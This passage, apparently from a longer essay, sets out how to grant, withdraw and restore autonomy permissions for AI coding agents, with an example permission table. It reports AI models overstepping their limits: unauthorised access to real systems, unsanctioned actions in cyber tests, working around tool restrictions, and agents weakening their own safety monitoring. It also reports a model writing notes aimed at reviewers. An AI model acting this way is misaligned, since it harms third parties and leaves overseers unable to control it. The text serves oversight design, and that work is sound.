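Most people who use coding agents follow no such procedure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how Claude Code users' habits changed with experience. At that time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from start to stop.

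Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's own use of Claude Code provides some support for this. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

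In these two findings, more interruptions among users in general count as a sign of active supervision, but fewer interventions among Anthropic's staff count as a sign that the agent deserves its freedom. Both readings may be right, but the frequency of interventions cannot show that trust was earned if a rise and a fall both count as good news.

Several details point towards habit. Anthropic acknowledges that some users may have turned off the prompts simply because they disliked them. People who had bad experiences may have stopped using the product long before 750 sessions, which would leave the more trusting users in the sample. The longest turns also grew steadily, from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, without jumping when better models came out. Some jumps would be likely if users were responding to each model's reliability. The paid testers in the August study also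 refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. In about a third, the user supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If these shares hold for experienced users, those users correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns.

Trust and habit probably both play a part. The study cannot separate them because it did not measure whether users who granted more freedom had agents that made fewer mistakes. A company could test this by planting harmful actions in the sessions of new and experienced users and comparing how many each group stops.

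Interrupting an agent is a poor substitute for approving its actions beforehand when an action is quick and irreversible. The PocketOS deletion, for example, took nine seconds. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, a model classified only 0.8% as irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Actions on complex tasks were also less likely to have any human involvement (67%) than actions on the simplest tasks (87%).

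Full automatic approval is also a problem for the company because it covers every skill at once. An engineer who has watched the agent fix 50 small bugs may turn off the approval prompts and, as a result, stop checking its database changes too. The company should therefore set the maximum permission for each skill centrally and let engineers make it stricter but not looser.

### When to withdraw a permission

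The trigger for withdrawing a permission has to suit how often the agent makes mistakes. On the shared test systems, the ticket-fixing agent makes about two mistakes a day, so a rule that demoted it after one mistake would do so every morning. The company can instead base the trigger there on total repair time over a week. In production, one failure is enough to withdraw the permission. An agent that fails once in 10,000 changes would be demoted about once in two years, which would cause little disruption. An agent right at the limit of one failure in 1,000 would be demoted about every ten weeks, and the engineers ought to review such an agent that often.

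Some triggers for withdrawing a permission should apply before any harm occurs. An attempt to get round a limiter matters even if it fails, because it shows what the agent would do if the limiter had a gap. An update to the agent, a broken rollback system or a new kind of work can also remove the grounds for a permission.

When a trigger flags a problem, it should immediately suspend the agent's permission until someone has examined the flag. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automatic monitors that flagged flawed training environments. Human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. With automatic suspension, a careless or busy reviewer delays the agent's work instead of prolonging the danger.

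### How far to step back

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. Fortune reported that the company then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo kept operating in the cities, where it was giving more than half a million rides a week.

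This withdrawal affected only freeway driving. Waymo's long safety record on surface streets was not a reason to keep the freeway permission, and losing that permission did not discredit the record. The pause extended beyond the state that had ordered it. This is sensible if the fault lies in software that every car shares, since a car in another state could make the same mistake. It was also Waymo's second freeway pause of the year, so the cars had already lost and regained this permission once.

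When the ticket-fixing agent makes a mistake, the company should likewise withdraw all the permissions that the same cause affects. If the agent misreads one service's settings, only changes to that service need approval again. If it uses a token it should not have had, the company should suspend the agent's access to everything that token can reach. Usually nobody knows the cause in the first hour, so it is safer to withdraw more permissions than seems necessary and restore some later.

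In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models, running without their usual cyber safeguards, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because of a misconfigured test environment. The UK's AI Security Institute then reported a similar problem in its own tests, where it had deliberately enabled internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

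Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It then restarted them group by group, on different conditions:

| What Anthropic paused | What it required before a restart |
|---|---|
| Internal cyber evaluations | Stronger isolation, and a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person |
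| Outside cyber evaluations | A commitment to new practices, including no internet access by default and a check of the sandbox before every evaluation |
| Most of the paused training | A similar classifier, adapted so that training would not encourage the model to evade it |
| The remaining high-risk training environments | A manual review for some, and a newer version of the classifier for others |

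A second, wider withdrawal came in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious behaviour: Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its browsing tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the company still cut its internal evaluations off from the internet until it could guarantee control of its agents.

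Cutting off the internet can be reasonable even after fairly minor incidents, because all four kinds of action went through a connection to systems outside the test. Closing that connection stops them all at once, including variants nobody has seen yet, and the evaluations can continue in a reduced form.

Withdrawing internet access is inconvenient, and it also stops the collection of evidence that could justify restoring access, because an agent without internet access produces no evidence about how it behaves with it. The ticket-fixing agent has the same problem whenever it loses a permission. Shadow running and replays of old tickets can provide some of the missing evidence, and a copy of selected websites could do the same for agents that need the internet.

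Sometimes developers should roll back an agent's training rather than tighten its permissions. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company discarded three days of training, returned to a version from before the habit appeared, and changed the training environments. Bowman recommends this kind of rollback. Tighter permissions would have contained the habit without removing it.

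### What the agent must show to return

The company should first find out why the trigger fired. Weber and Taneja distinguish three causes of a falling score. If the agent has got worse, the company should go back to an earlier version and review more of the agent's work. If the people have changed how they work, for instance by adopting new naming rules, the agent needs new examples. If the company has changed its standard for good work, it should rescore the old records before comparing them with new ones. The automatic demotion was reasonable in all three cases, but only the first requires repairing the agent.

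After a demotion, the framework requires the agent to meet the whole promotion rule again, with a new human decision. The condition that the correction rate must have fallen is then almost no test, because the comparison may be with the bad weeks that caused the demotion. The decision therefore has to depend on the agent's absolute record.

If the company uses the sequential test for production changes, an agent that fails needs about 2,560 more clean changes to make up for it, or 128 working days with an engineer approving its changes. Retraining the agent restarts the count, although replayed tickets can shorten the wait. The replay should include the incident and several variants, since an agent that has learned to avoid one command may still make the same mistake with another.

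A person must also be able to check whether a return condition has been met. "Until we can guarantee control" can't be checked this way, because no number of clean runs can guarantee that the next one will be clean. Anthropic's August conditions, such as a manual review of each environment, are easier to verify. The company could write similar conditions of its own: the engineers have identified the cause, 300 replayed variants show no repeat, and someone outside the agent's team has read the results.

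### Turning an incident into a rule

An incident can also leave behind a new limit. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, automate this for agents built on language models. AIR works in four steps:

1. After the agent uses a tool, AIR checks any rules attached to that tool. A rule describes an incident in plain language, such as a sensitive file now lying in an unprotected folder.
2. If an incident has happened, the agent follows the rule's instructions to contain and repair it, for example by deleting the copied file.
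3. The agent stops its original task.
4. A language model writes a new rule that applies earlier, to the agent's plans. In this case, the rule blocks any plan to copy files from system folders into users' folders.

The researchers tested AIR on a coding agent, a simulated household robot and a web-browsing agent. The table counts the incidents the agents actually caused.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Repeat prevented by a new rule |
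|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 that allowed repair | 535 |
| Household robot | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

Only about a fifth of the coding incidents could be even partly repaired. In the rest, such as those where files had already been deleted or posted online, the new rule could protect only against a repeat. AIR is therefore useful for mistakes that the company has decided to allow, but it cannot replace a limiter that stops the first irreversible mistake.

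The high detection rates also depend on the incident descriptions AIR was given beforehand. Developers wrote these from the categories in the test sets, so the incidents were of expected kinds. Nobody at the company had thought of the rounding error in the invoices, so AIR would have had no rule to detect it. When a language model wrote the descriptions instead, detection for the coding agent fell to 85%.

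Some of the model's rules were too narrow and others too broad. One rule forbade the robot to put a metal fork in the microwave but didn't cover other metal objects. Another, that the microwave may cause a fire, could stop the robot from heating a potato. The model also proposed impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people need to check such rules.

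AIR raised no false alarms on 50 harmless household tasks and 35 harmless browser tasks. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the browser agent completed only eight of its 35 tasks and the test included no coding tasks. The checks made harmless tasks take about 40% longer.

The company can use the same sequence but have an engineer check each rule. After each incident, a model drafts a rule, and the engineer corrects it and runs it against a few hundred old tickets. The rule is too broad if it would have blocked many sound changes, and too narrow if it lets through a slightly altered version of the incident. Rules also accumulate, so each should have an owner and a review date. Otherwise the agent may still be restricted by precautions against faults that the engineers fixed years ago.

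### Keeping the limits out of the agent's reach

Granting and withdrawing permissions works only if the agent can't edit them itself. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring.

The ticket-fixing agent could remove a limit on itself without any sign of bad intent. Suppose a ticket asks it to silence an alert that keeps waking the engineer on duty, and the same alert triggers the withdrawal of the agent's production access. Completing the ticket would remove that trigger. The company should therefore keep the permission table, triggers and monitoring settings in a system that the agent's accounts cannot change, and send any ticket that concerns them to a person. The agent may ask for a stricter limit, but it should have no way to loosen one, including through another agent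 or a borrowed account.

In AIR, the agent judges whether it has caused an incident and helps to write the rule that will restrict it. An agent that has learned to protect its reward could overlook the incident or write a rule that blocks almost nothing, so a separate model should judge incidents and write the rules.

The record of the agent's actions needs protection as well, since promotions depend on it. In the log that Khan and Kumar built, each entry contains a code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code. Changing an old entry makes every later code wrong. When they altered one entry as a test, the program detected it. Checking all 42,398 entries took about a third of a second, so the company could run the check before every promotion. The latest code has to be stored somewhere else, or an agent with access to the whole log could change an entry and recalculate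 the later codes.

### The completed permission table

The company can now fill in the whole procedure for its four classes of action.

| Class of action | Gate | Limiter after the gate | Withdrawal trigger | Who decides on promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing its own branch | Engineers confirm that the sandbox has no way out and holds no outside credentials | Sandbox and allowlist of network addresses | An attempt to leave the sandbox, or a credential found inside it | The engineer who runs the sandbox |
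| Changing shared test systems | 300 changes on a copy, none of which takes a system down | Test-only token, command allowlist, snapshots, a cap on changes per hour, and a learned limiter in place of routine approvals | Repair time above twice the weekly limit, or an attempt to reach production | The team that uses the test systems |
| Changing production, for each kind of change | 3,000 changes of that kind without a failure, all by one frozen version | Gradual release, automatic rollback, daily invoice checks, and a later review of a random 10% of changes | One failure that reaches users, a broken rollback system, or an update to the agent | The head of engineering, on evidence from outside the agent's team |
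| Deleting data that has no backup | None, because the agent never gets this permission | A database account without the right to delete | An attempt to delete by any other route | Nobody; an engineer makes any necessary deletion by hand |

The 300 changes are evidence that the agent takes down a test system on fewer than one change in 100. An engineer approves each action in a class until the agent passes the gate for that class. The learned limiter must pass its own trial before it replaces the engineers' approvals.

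When a trigger fires, the approval prompt returns immediately for that class, and the system rejects any action still queued. If the agent has tried to leave the sandbox, reach production without permission or get around the deletion ban, it loses all write access until an engineer finds out why. After an update to the agent, the prompts return in production until the new version passes a replay of stored tickets that were not in its training data.

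Suppose the agent has passed the production gate for routine changes, and the company counted billing changes as routine. The daily check then finds invoices that are off by a cent. Within minutes, all routine production changes need approval again, and two billing changes in the queue fail. The agent keeps working on its own branch and the test systems.

By the afternoon, the engineers find that the agent rounds each line of an invoice instead of the total. They restore the permission for everything except billing, because the fault is in billing and the head of engineering agrees that the rest of the agent's record is still valid. They add a rule that compares invoice totals before each release, and test it on last year's billing changes. They then treat billing as a separate skill. At two a day, 3,000 billing changes would take about six years, so an engineer will keep approving them.
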